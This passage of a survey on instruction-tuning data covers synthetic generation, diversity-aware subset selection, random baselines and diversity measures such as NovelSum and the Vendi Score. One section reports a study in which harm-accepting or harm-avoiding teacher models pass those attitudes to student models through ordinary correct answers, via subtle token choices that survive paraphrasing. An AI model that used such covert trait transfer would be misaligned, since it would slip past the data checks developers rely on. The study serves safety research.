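| SynAlign | 58.8 | 70.7 | 11.3 |
| FAC Synthesis | 62.6 | 76.2 | 20.3 |

With 2,000 examples, FAC Synthesis roughly matched the win rate that Magpie, another generation method, achieved with 300,000. The best evidence that coverage caused the gains comes from an experiment on toxicity detection. The team kept the dataset at 200 examples while raising the share of missing features it covered from 30% to 100%, and results improved at every step.

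The method has an advantage over general-purpose ones such as Evol-Instruct because it starts with text that represents the target task. It therefore fills known gaps, which is easier than producing variety without a target. The team warns that features from a single layer of the model may not be enough for complex reasoning.

Li and colleagues tested temperature on toxicity detection. With a Llama model writing the examples, the score rose from 46.7 at a temperature of 0.4 to 49.1 at 0.8, then fell to 46.4 at 1.2. With GPT-4o mini, it stayed near 45 throughout. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the temperature.

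### One teacher behind many prompts

All of these methods vary the prompts, but usually one model writes all the answers. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, asked whether a student model's writing reveals which teacher model wrote its training answers. They trained each copy of GPT-2 on answers from one of five teachers (two Llama models, two Mistral and one Gemma), using the same tasks for each teacher. They then looked at part-of-speech patterns, which are sequences of four word types, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition ("the old house by").

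A simple classifier using the 50 most common patterns identified the teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, where guessing would give 20%. (The paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its table for some datasets.) Overall similarity between the student's and the teacher's texts was almost useless for identifying the teacher. On Alpaca, whose instructions cover many kinds of task, accuracy was 55% with the patterns and 56% with short word sequences, so varied instructions evidently don't erase a teacher's style. But the test was fairly easy, because the true teacher was always among the five candidates.

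A student can pick up a teacher's attitudes as well as its style. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested this with attitudes to harm by fine-tuning copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, such as a change to a system that carries a 2% chance of injury. One copy learned to go ahead in such cases and another to hold back. Neither copy changed significantly in general ability or in how often it refused harmful requests.

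These two teachers and the original model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and only to questions that every version had answered correctly. This left 6,943 questions, with no harmful requests or refusals among them. They trained three smaller models on each teacher's answers and tested these students on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one case, faster delivery routes halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the student avoided the harm.

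| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The gap between students of the two altered teachers ranges from 15 to 28 points. Repeating the training with other random seeds gave gaps of 19 and 23 points for Qwen2.5-7B, so 28 is at the high end. Two of the students avoided harm more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before any training. That teacher's effect is visible only when its students are compared with the original teacher's students, which avoided harm much more often.

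The transfer also depends on the teacher. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teachers, the gaps were about 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral-8B and almost zero for Granite-4.1-8B. The students also did not change consistently in how often they complied with harmful requests. Tang and Yen created the difference between the teachers on purpose, so the gaps are not an estimate of what happens with two ordinary models.

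Part of the signal lies in the about 2% of answer positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens after the same text. Leaving those positions out of training cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite-4.1-8B. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't reduce it. People would be unlikely to spot these tokens, many of which are ordinary words such as "how" and "hold".

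Adding variety by rewording the answers did not remove the effect. When another model paraphrased every answer, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm significantly more often in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. Later preference training made students of both the original and the harm-accepting teachers more cautious, but a gap remained (52.1% against 39.3% for Qwen2.5-7B). The students faithfully imitate something the developer never meant to teach, unlike in teacher hacking, where a student drifts away from the target its teacher stands in for. Replacing harm-accepting answers with ones from the original teacher raised harm avoidance without a significant loss of accuracy. A developer who worries about one teacher's attitudes may therefore gain more from changing which model answers the prompts than from writing more prompts.

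## Choosing a varied subset: the QDIT algorithm and the random baseline

Generating instructions with a model costs so little that developers often have far more of them than they want to train on. Public collections of a million examples are common, and they contain many near-copies and poor answers. A selection method picks a small subset to train on. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, proposed Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning (QDIT), in which one number sets the weight of diversity relative to quality. By changing that number, they could vary the diversity of the chosen prompts while keeping the pool, the number of examples and the training procedure the same.

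### How QDIT picks examples

QDIT measures diversity with the facility-location function, which comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Here the customers are all the prompts in the pool V, and the warehouses are the chosen prompts A:

d(A) = sum over every v in V of [ the highest sim(a, v) for any a in A ]

Here, sim is the cosine similarity between two prompts' embeddings. The sum includes each pool prompt's similarity to the nearest chosen prompt, so choosing a second prompt very close to the first adds almost nothing. The sum doesn't use the answers, so it measures only prompt diversity or, more strictly, how well the chosen prompts cover the pool. If 90% of the prompts in the pool are about late parcels, so are 90% of the terms in the sum.

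For quality, q(a), the team used ChatGPT's ratings of the Alpaca examples and a reward model's scores for the other pools. A weight α between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

score of a = (1 − α) × [ d(A with a added) − d(A) ] + α × q(a)

The algorithm starts with an empty subset, scores every remaining example, adds the one with the highest score, and repeats this until the subset is full. Suppose it has to choose two of these four prompts (the numbers are invented):

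| Prompt | sim to A | sim to B | sim to C | sim to D | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Summarise this email | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B: Give me the gist of this message | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C: Write a poem about the sea | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| D: Write a song about a storm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Before any prompt is chosen, the diversity gain of each prompt is the sum of its row of similarities, which is 2.2 for A, 2.3 for B, 2.1 for C and 1.8 for D. With α = 0.5, A scores 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.55 and is chosen first, ahead of B at 1.50. In the second round, B adds only 0.2 to the diversity because A already covers it, so it scores 0.45. C adds 0.8 for itself and 0.5 for D, whose nearest chosen prompt would be C instead of A. This gives C a score of 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.90. D would add as much diversity as C, but it scores only 0.75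 because its quality is lower, so the algorithm picks A and C. With α = 0.9, it would pick A and B, which are two versions of the same request.

Gains in diversity shrink as the subset fills up, so quality counts for more in the later picks. Greedy selection doesn't always find the best subset, but with α = 0 it is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible diversity, and no fast algorithm can guarantee more. A naive version would be far too slow for a million prompts. With standard shortcuts, such as scoring only a random sample of candidates in each round, the team chose 10,000 examples in about nine minutes on one GPU. That is about 2% of the compute needed to train on them, not counting the embeddings and quality scores.

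### Average and worst-case results

Bukharin and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on subsets of five pools. Claude 2 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca, judging each pair in both orders. The winning score is 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons, so a score of 1 means wins and losses are equal. To measure worst-case performance, they repeated the calculation on the 10% of test prompts that a reward model scored lowest.

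| Pool (examples chosen) | Average: random | Average: quality only | Average: QDIT | Hardest 10%: random | Hardest 10%: quality only | Hardest 10%: QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (10,000 of 1.3 million) | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| LMSYS-Chat (10,000 of 1 million) | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Mixed (10,000 of 270,000) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
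| Alpaca (3,000 of 52,000) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Dolly (1,000 of 15,000) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

QDIT has the best average on all five pools. On the hardest prompts, it beats quality-only selection on four pools, but on Alpaca a random subset does as well as QDIT. Across the pools, adding diversity to quality raised the winning score by 4.2% on average and by 6.3% on the hardest prompts. The reward model's scores rose by 1.5% on average, by 5.2% on the lowest-scoring tenth and by almost nothing on the highest-scoring tenth. These scores are less independent evidence, because on four of the pools the quality ratings also came from a reward model.

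The result on hard prompts held for Alpaca when three other judge models replaced Claude 2. Values of α between 0.5 and 0.9 usually worked best, and performance fell sharply at 0.1, where diversity dominates.

### Why quality and diversity pull apart

The subset with the highest average quality is the top of the ranking, so swapping in any other example for variety lowers the average or leaves it unchanged. The size of the drop depends on which kinds of examples are rated highly. If a rater likes long explanations, the top of the ranking will be full of them. In Alpaca, selecting by quality alone produced a narrower range of verbs and objects than random selection did. QDIT could add a good deal of diversity before quality fell much, presumably because many examples have nearly the same rating.

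Variety probably helps the worst cases most because similar examples bring diminishing returns. A model learns little from a fifty-first training example close to a test prompt, but may learn a lot from the first. Bukharin and colleagues describe a test prompt asking for help making a short video. The nearest example in the quality-only subset had nothing to do with videos, and the model trained on that subset only repeated the user's requirements. QDIT's subset included a request for a short video on nutrition, and its model made useful suggestions. QDIT's subsets were closer to the test prompts on every pool, though the team warns that it is hard to attribute the gains directly to this.

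Results on DROP, a standard reading-comprehension test, support the same conclusion. With UltraChat, the model scored 26.2 after random selection, 17.0 after quality-only selection and 26.7 with QDIT, and the pattern was similar with Alpaca. Ranking by quality had apparently removed something useful for DROP. With the mixed pool, however, the model scored higher after quality-only selection than after random selection.

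### Clusters, centres and near neighbours

K-means sampling groups the embeddings into k clusters, each around its own average point, and takes examples from every cluster. The method is simple, but it takes examples from a cluster even if all of them are poor. Bukharin and colleagues took equal numbers of the best-rated examples from each cluster. The average result was slightly worse than QDIT's, and the worst-case result was often much worse.

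K-center greedy repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from its nearest chosen neighbour. In the example above, after choosing prompt A, it would pick D, which is least like A and has the lowest quality. The method favours odd prompts, and in a messy pool many of these may be mistakes. A single odd prompt has little influence on facility location, which adds up similarities over the whole pool.

DEITA, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, ranks examples by complexity and quality. To build the scorers, the team had ChatGPT rewrite 2,000 examples in five steps of increasing complexity or quality and then rank and score the versions. They trained small models to predict those scores. DEITA goes down the ranked list and skips any example that is too similar to one already chosen. This removes near-copies but doesn't ensure coverage, so the subset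 can still leave out whole topics.

The DEITA team tested the diversity filter by training LLaMA 13B on 6,000 examples. With examples from a good pool of 300,000, the model scored 6.17 on MT-Bench using the filter and 5.82 using random selection. With a weaker pool of 100,000, the scores were 4.68 and 4.34. But in the paper's tests of complexity and quality, a random 6,000 from the weaker pool scored 4.93, so the two random baselines from that pool differed by 0.59, more than the filter's gain of about 0.35 in either pool.

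### Putting diversity into the training weights

All of these methods either keep an example or drop it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, instead give each example a weight that sets how much it counts in training. Their aim is to stop a model from losing old skills while it learns a new one. The weights w add up to one and maximise

sum of w × c + η × log(determinant of S) − τ × KL(w‖uniform weights)

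Early in training, the contribution c is high for examples the original model already handles well, which protects old skills. Later, it is high for examples the current model still gets wrong. S is the covariance matrix of the model's internal features, computed over the weighted examples. The determinant of S grows as these examples spread out in more directions.

Suppose three quarters of the examples differ from the average by one unit on one feature, and the rest differ by one unit on a second, unrelated feature. With equal weights, the determinant is 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. If the smaller group gets half the total weight, the determinant rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The diversity term raises the weight of unusual examples, and the KL term limits this increase. Because the expression is smooth, the weights can change as the model does, which a fixed set of clusters doesn't allow.

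When the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, ordinary training scored 63.2 overall, averaged across a mathematics test and several general ones. DRIVE scored 67.3, or 65.5 without the diversity term. A version that replaced the diversity term with balancing across seven clusters scored 65.0. Variety seems to help even when no examples are thrown away. But DRIVE computes the diversity term only over the current batch and the 128 most recent examples, so it can't correct a gap in the dataset as a whole.

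### The case for choosing at random

Papers on selection often show that a subset beats the full pool, but this is weak evidence for the method because a random subset of the same size may do so too. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared six methods with five random draws each time. They chose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and from about 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following for four of the six methods. DiverseEvol uses k-center greedy, and ZIP selects texts that compress poorly together, which means they have little repetition between them. IFD selects answers that are hard to predict even with the instruction, and cross-entropy selects answers to which the model gives a low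 probability.

| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 57.0 to 59.3 | 51.6 to 54.0 | 58.5 to 59.6 | 52.8 to 54.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Full pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

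Xia and colleagues conclude that no method reliably beats random selection, and none of their significance tests came close to showing a difference. But those tests were weak because they compared sets of scores that range from about 30 on one benchmark to over 80 on another, which would make a consistent one-point advantage hard to detect.

The two diversity methods beat all five random draws in four of their eight results, while a method no better than random selection would do so about one time in six. However, the margins were all under one point, and DiverseEvol needed five to seven days on eight GPUs. The four quality methods did much worse, beating every random draw in only one of 16 results and falling below the worst draw in nine.

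When the quality methods had to choose within k-means clusters, cross-entropy improved by 4.9 points on Llama3-8B and 3.2 on Qwen2-7B. The methods then matched random selection but did not beat it. A random sample of a varied pool is already varied because it keeps the pool's mixture. Ranking by a single score narrows that mixture, and clustering largely restores it.

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested four selection strategies on LLaMA-7B in more than 60 configurations, using smaller pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval. It was also the only strategy with a diversity filter, although its scorers differed too. Cherry, which relies on IFD scores, was the best strategy for selecting 5,000 examples from the Dolly pool but the worst for selecting 10,000.

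The ranking also depended on the test. Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval were barely related for small subsets and almost negatively related for the largest. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes a similar split, in which IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval but did worse on a set of reasoning problems. A developer who chooses a selection method by one benchmark may therefore choose one that suits a different skill from the one they need.

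Selection can also be expensive. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that selecting with DEITA cost about twice as much as training on the entire pool for three of their four datasets. On Alpaca, for example, selection cost $34 and training on the full pool cost $16. Still, the selection strategies did pick out useful examples. Models trained on random subsets of the examples that no strategy had chosen were usually the worst of all.

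### When selection beats chance

Selection has worked best when the developer has examples of the tasks the model is meant to do. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, chose up to 2.5 million examples from a pool of 5.8 million. Their best method, RDS+, starts with tens or hundreds of examples from the target tasks. It represents every text by an average of the model's internal states, then takes each target example in turn and adds the most similar example left in the pool to the training set. The table shows average scores on seven tests after training Llama 2 7B on 326,000 examples.

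| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| IFD | 35.7 |
| Random | 44.5 |
| Random, with equal numbers from each source | 47.5 |
| Mixture chosen by people (Tülu 2) | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 |

RDS+ matched training on the whole pool while using about 6% of the data. Most of the pool's examples came from two sources, and balancing the sources in a random sample gained three points. Only two of the selection methods beat this balanced sample. Balanced random sampling lets a developer without target examples add variety with little compute, although balancing made almost no difference to the average score on a second pool, Tülu 3.

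The target examples have to be varied as well. Ivison and colleagues got a good result (50.4) with the first pool when they used the hard chat prompts of Arena-Hard as the target. With the Tülu 3 pool and Llama 3.1 8B, the same target led to a score of 67.3, well below random selection at about 75. Results on AlpacaEval improved, but scores on multilingual question answering and reading comprehension fell by around 20 points. Narrow targets can thus leave the same kind of gaps as ranking by quality.

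Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. Picking examples from the pool for each target example in turn usually worked better than ranking the whole pool by similarity to the closest target, which may fill the subset with examples close to only a few targets.

In their experiments with 500 to 10,000 examples, targeted selection helped most with small subsets, and random selection often caught up as the subsets grew. They also derived a limit on how much targeted selection can gain over a random subset of B examples. One term in the limit shrinks as B grows, while another, which depends on how far the pool is from the target, doesn't. The proof assumes a much simpler kind of loss than a language model has, but the conclusion is plausible because a large random sample from a pool that resembles the target will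 resemble it too. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) supports this conclusion, as its selection method was only slightly better than random selection when the pool and the target data came from the same source.

In both studies, the gain in accuracy over random selection was largest for small subsets. Ivison and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite because they also counted the compute used for selection. RDS+ has to process the whole pool however few examples it picks, so it made up for its extra compute only from about 326,000 examples upwards. A developer who reuses the stored representations for many subsets would reach the break-even point sooner.

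There is less evidence for selection without target examples, but it is growing. Xia and colleagues themselves found a rule that beat every random draw for Llama3-8B, though it brought no such gain for Qwen2-7B. They grouped the pool into clusters and chose examples by length within each, which gave Llama3-8B 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat. They suggest that weaker base models benefit more from long texts. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), which selects prompts by how much a model's answers to them differ, reports its largest gains on noisy pools.

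Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) challenge the random baseline most directly in *H-MSAE*. They chose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tülu 3 training set and trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on them. Their method learns a hierarchy of concepts from the embeddings and favours high-quality examples of concepts that the subset doesn't yet cover well. It also sets quotas for length, because its quality scorer, taken from DEITA, tends to give short examples higher scores. The method beat random selection and the full pool at all three sizes, and had a higher overall average than QDIT and DEITA. The gains were smaller on objective benchmarks, where questions have a definite answer, than on subjective ones.

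## Measuring variety: NovelSum and eleven earlier measures

Selection methods such as QDIT, DEITA and k-center greedy define diversity differently. Comparing the methods can't show which definition is best, because they also treat quality differently. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) compared the definitions directly in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*. They built 53 training sets, fine-tuned a model on each, and checked how well eleven existing diversity measures correlated with the models' scores. They also designed a new measure, NovelSum, which correlated with the scores more strongly than any of the eleven.

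### How the experiment worked

Each dataset had 10,000 examples. The team drew most of the datasets from a pool of 396,000 conversations from ShareGPT (chats that users had shared), UltraChat and WizardLM. It selected examples at random, with k-means sampling, with k-center greedy, with DEITA's similarity filter or with QDIT's diversity score alone. Another method, Farthest, picked the examples with the largest total distance to all the others. Some datasets were random samples from a single source, such as Alpaca or Dolly. To make datasets that clearly lacked variety, the team also repeated between 1 and 5,000 examples until there were 10,000.

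Prompts and answers therefore varied together. The number of examples stayed the same, and the team assumed that their average quality did too, because no method used a quality filter.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and had GPT-4 score the resulting models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. They converted each benchmark's scores to standard deviations above or below the average and added the two. They compared each diversity measure with this total by averaging two correlation coefficients, Pearson's (which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line) and Spearman's (which compares only rankings). They repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 datasets.

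### Words, distances and distributions

Two of the eleven measures are lexical. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number. The team calculated it on 30 random tokens from each example and averaged the results. The other, vocd-D, fits a curve to how this ratio falls as the samples get longer. Both measure one example at a time, so they can't detect repetition between examples. The dataset made of one example repeated 10,000 times had the highest type-token ratio, 0.887.

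The other nine use embeddings, which the team took from the model it was training. Seven of these depend on how far apart the examples are. The simplest two are

summed distance = sum over all ordered pairs of d(x, y)

nearest-neighbour distance = average over every x of d(x, nearest other example)

The team calculated summed distance twice, once with cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) and once with Euclidean distance. Cluster inertia is the sum of the squared distances from each example to the centre of its cluster. Radius is a kind of average of the spread along each dimension of the embedding.

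*The Vendi Score* (2022) gives the formula behind G-Vendi, the score that Jung and colleagues applied to gradients. The calculation starts with a table K of the similarities between all n examples and takes the eigenvalues λ of K/n, which add up to one and indicate how much of the dataset lies in each independent direction:

Vendi Score = exp( −sum of λ × log λ )

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical texts have a Vendi Score of 1, unrelated texts score 2, and texts with a similarity of 0.9 score 1.22. Yang and colleagues used a variant from *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) that gives more weight to rare kinds of example, which raises the score for a similarity of 0.9 to 1.44.

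Log-determinant distance comes from Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*. They select data with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over subsets in which a subset's probability is proportional to the determinant of its similarity table. For two texts, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 1 for unrelated texts, 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0 for exact copies, so the process rarely picks similar texts together. The same determinant gives a measure for a whole dataset:

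log-determinant distance = (1/n) × log( det(R) / det(L) )

L is the dataset's similarity table, and R is the table for the same number of points scattered at random over a sphere. A smaller distance from R means more diversity. Yang and colleagues left out R and used the logarithm of det(L), so in their version higher values mean more diversity.

Yang and colleagues' figures for this measure are probably unreliable. A single exact copy of an example makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, which happened in all the runs with repeated examples. Wang and colleagues also warn that plain similarity scores make the determinant zero whenever a dataset has far more examples than the embedding has dimensions. They switched to another similarity function to avoid this, but Yang and colleagues used cosine similarity on 10,000 examples with 4,096-dimensional embeddings.

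The last two measures compare the dataset with the pool it came from. One is facility location, the diversity function in QDIT. The other, partition entropy, divides the pool into 1,000 clusters and uses the share p of the chosen examples that falls in each:

partition entropy = −sum of p × log p

With base-2 logarithms, an even spread over all the clusters gives 9.97, and a dataset from a single cluster gives 0. Random samples of the pool scored 9.80. Farthest scored 6.52, because the most distant examples come from relatively few clusters.

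### From summed distance to NovelSum

*Measuring Diversity* (2024) sets out three requirements for a diversity measure. It should rise when items move apart, it should not rate a collection with duplicates above a more varied one without them, and it should change smoothly. Average distance fails the second requirement. Counting each pair in both directions, the distances between ten examples on a line add up to 450 if five are at 0 and five at 9, but only 330 if there is one at each whole number from 0 to 9.

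Nearest-neighbour distance has the opposite problem. It was almost zero when each of 5,000 examples appeared twice, just as it was when each of 50 appeared 200 times. NovelSum is a compromise between the two. For each example, it ranks all the others from nearest to farthest and divides each distance by its rank:

novelty of x = d(x, nearest) + d(x, second nearest)/2 + d(x, third nearest)/3 + …

NovelSum is the sum of the novelty of all the examples. The table shows this calculation for two datasets of three points on a line, without a second adjustment for density.

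| Dataset | Novelty of first point | Novelty of second point | Novelty of third point | NovelSum | Summed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 + 10/2 = 6 | 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 | 9 + 10/2 = 14 | 25.5 | 40 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 5 + 10/2 = 10 | 5 + 5/2 = 7.5 | 5 + 10/2 = 10 | 27.5 | 40 |

Summed distance is the same for both datasets, but NovelSum is lower for the first because its points at 0 and 1 are almost copies of each other.

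The rank weights fall slowly. In a dataset of 10,000, the nearest neighbour has about 10% of the total weight and the nearest 99 have just over half. When the team built a dataset of that size by repeating 100 examples 100 times each, every example's nearest 99 neighbours were copies of itself, so just over half the weight went to distances of zero. NovelSum (whose scores the team reports on a small scale) fell from 0.675 for a random sample to 0.461, while average distance stayed at 0.634.

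This weighting doesn't fully meet the second requirement. For the ten points on a line, it scores the two piles of copies slightly higher (67.1) than the evenly spaced points (66.7). This may happen only in such simple cases, since NovelSum fell steadily as the team increased the repetition in the real datasets.

The second adjustment deals with subjects such as mathematics and coding, where examples lie close together in the embedding space but can still teach different things. NovelSum multiplies the distance to each neighbour y by a density factor:

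density factor of y = 1 / √( sum of distances from y to its 10 nearest neighbours in the pool )

If that sum is 1 for a coding question and 4 for a travel question, the factors are 1 and 0.5. The same distance then counts twice as much when the neighbour is the coding question. The factor relies on the assumption that crowded regions contain more information. But a region may also be crowded because the pool holds thousands of near-copies, and then the factor gives redundant data more weight. The factor also depends on the pool, so NovelSum values from different pools aren't comparable.

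### Correlations with model performance

| Measure | Family | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Lexical | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | Lexical | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Log-determinant distance | Distance | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Summed distance (cosine) | Distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi Score | Distance | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Summed distance (Euclidean) | Distance | 0.81 | 0.51 |
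| Cluster inertia | Distance | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius | Distance | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Facility location | Distribution | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Partition entropy | Distribution | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | Both | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Facility location lost nearly all its predictive value on Qwen. With Qwen's embeddings, it gave nearly every dataset about the same score, and the lowest score went to the dataset selected by k-center greedy, which produced the best model.

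The rank weights account for most of NovelSum's advantage. On LLaMA, plain cosine distance gives 0.76, adding the rank weights raises this to 0.91, and adding the density factor as well raises it to 0.97. Without the rank weights, the density factor lowers the result from 0.76 to 0.55.

Yang and colleagues also turned the measure into a selection method, NovelSelect. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the example with the greatest novelty relative to those already chosen. They picked 10,000 examples from the pool and averaged three runs on LLaMA-3-8B. NovelSelect scored 6.47 on MT-Bench and had a 78.1% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 6.18 and 75.5% for random selection and 6.33 and 75.5% for K-means sampling, the next best method. Selection took about an hour on eight GPUs, plus up to two hours for the embeddings, while training on the whole pool would have taken about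 40 hours.

NovelSelect is better evidence for the measure than the correlations are, because the team deliberately raised NovelSum (to 0.762, against 0.693 for k-means) and the scores rose too. But its subsets represented the pool less evenly than random ones (partition entropy of 9.23 against 9.80), and their average distance was even higher than Farthest's (0.821 against 0.789). So NovelSelect seems to work mainly by choosing examples that lie far apart, as k-center greedy does. A k-center method brought little or no gain over random selection in tests by Xia and colleagues, so NovelSelect's result needs repeating on other pools and models.

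### How much the duplicates explain

The correlation of 0.97 includes results from some very poor datasets. The paper's list of runs adds up to 53 only if it includes the three NovelSelect runs, which the team says it left out of the correlations. That leaves 50 runs, 24 of which contain repeated examples. The five ordinary methods that draw on the full pool had combined scores between 1.05 and 1.32, while 100 examples repeated 100 times scored −1.35. A measure that separates heavily repeated data from the rest can have a high correlation even if it can't rank the ordinary methods. Repetition also reduces the number of different examples a model sees, so some of the correlation may reflect quantity.

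A stricter test uses only those five methods: random, k-means, k-center greedy, QDIT and DEITA's filter. The published averages give these Pearson correlations with performance:

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Summed distance (cosine) | −0.07 | 0.81 |
| Vendi Score | −0.13 | 0.63 |
| Facility location | 0.02 | −0.83 |

NovelSum is the only one of the four measures with a strong positive correlation on both models, so repeated examples don't explain all of its success. On Qwen, though, it did no better than summed distance. Five averages are also too few for firm conclusions, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

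NovelSum's correlation also depends on its settings. Yang and colleagues raised the rank weights to the power 1 and the summed distances in the density factor to the power 0.5. Raising the rank weights to the power 2 instead lowers the correlation on LLaMA from 0.97 to 0.81, and raising the summed distances to the power 1 lowers it to 0.76. Both are below partition entropy's 0.86. The team tested these alternatives on the same LLaMA datasets that gave the 0.97, so the 0.90 on Qwen is probably a fairer estimate of how well NovelSum works on new data.

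"Performance" here also means scores given by GPT-4 on two chat benchmarks, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-7B on different selections of 10,000 Alpaca examples, the AlpacaEval win rate was 18% with random selection, 26% with their determinantal method and 39% with the longest answers. On the more varied UltraChat, their method beat random selection by only one point. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) found a correlation of 0.73 between answer length and performance. Yang and colleagues removed examples shorter than 256 tokens but didn't otherwise control for length, so a measure that rates datasets with longer answers as more varied could look better than it is.

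The choice of representation can matter as much as the formula. When Wang and colleagues represented each example by its gradient, they found a correlation of −0.85 between log-determinant distance and instruction-following performance (negative because a smaller distance means more diversity). With either of two kinds of embedding, the same formula was not a useful predictor.

### Newer measures and what they were tested on

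A measure can predict performance without measuring diversity, because it may reflect some other property of the data that helps the model. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* and test 21 measures without training any model on the data. They built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, and varied only one property within a sequence: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were from one another. A good measure should rank the five datasets in order of diversity.

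Graph Entropy, which measures how evenly each item's distances to the others are distributed, did best on sentences from Wikipedia, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Cluster inertia reached 0.85, nearest-neighbour distance 0.82 and the Vendi Score 0.77. Average distance is the most common choice, but it did much worse, and Su and colleagues advise against it. Nearest-neighbour distance did well partly because the datasets didn't contain many exact copies, which make it unreliable. The benchmark doesn't include NovelSum.

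*emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the same group that calculates 22 measures with any embedding model. In one demonstration, the group compared about 800 essays by people with the same number by language models on the same topics. The Vendi Scores were similar with embeddings that represent meaning (89.0 for people and 83.8 for models), but with embeddings that represent style, the people's essays scored about twice as high (3.3 compared with 1.57). A dataset can therefore look varied or uniform depending on the embedding. The group has not tested the tool's measures against the performance of fine-tuned models.

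PLDiv, which Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective*, introduced, measures the shape of a dataset. Imagine linking any two examples closer than some threshold and slowly raising the threshold. Separate groups merge until everything is connected, and a merge at distance w adds w²/4 to the score. This is the same as finding the shortest network that connects all the examples:

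PLDiv = ¼ × sum of the squared lengths of the network's links

For the points 0, 1 and 10, the links are 1 and 9 long and the score is 20.5. For 0, 5 and 10, the score is 12.5, so PLDiv ranks these two datasets in the opposite order to NovelSum. Adding an exact copy leaves the score unchanged because the new link has length zero. But replacing a distinct example with a copy can raise the score. The points 0, 0 and 10 score 25, because the lengths are squared and one wide gap therefore adds more than two smaller gaps with the same total.

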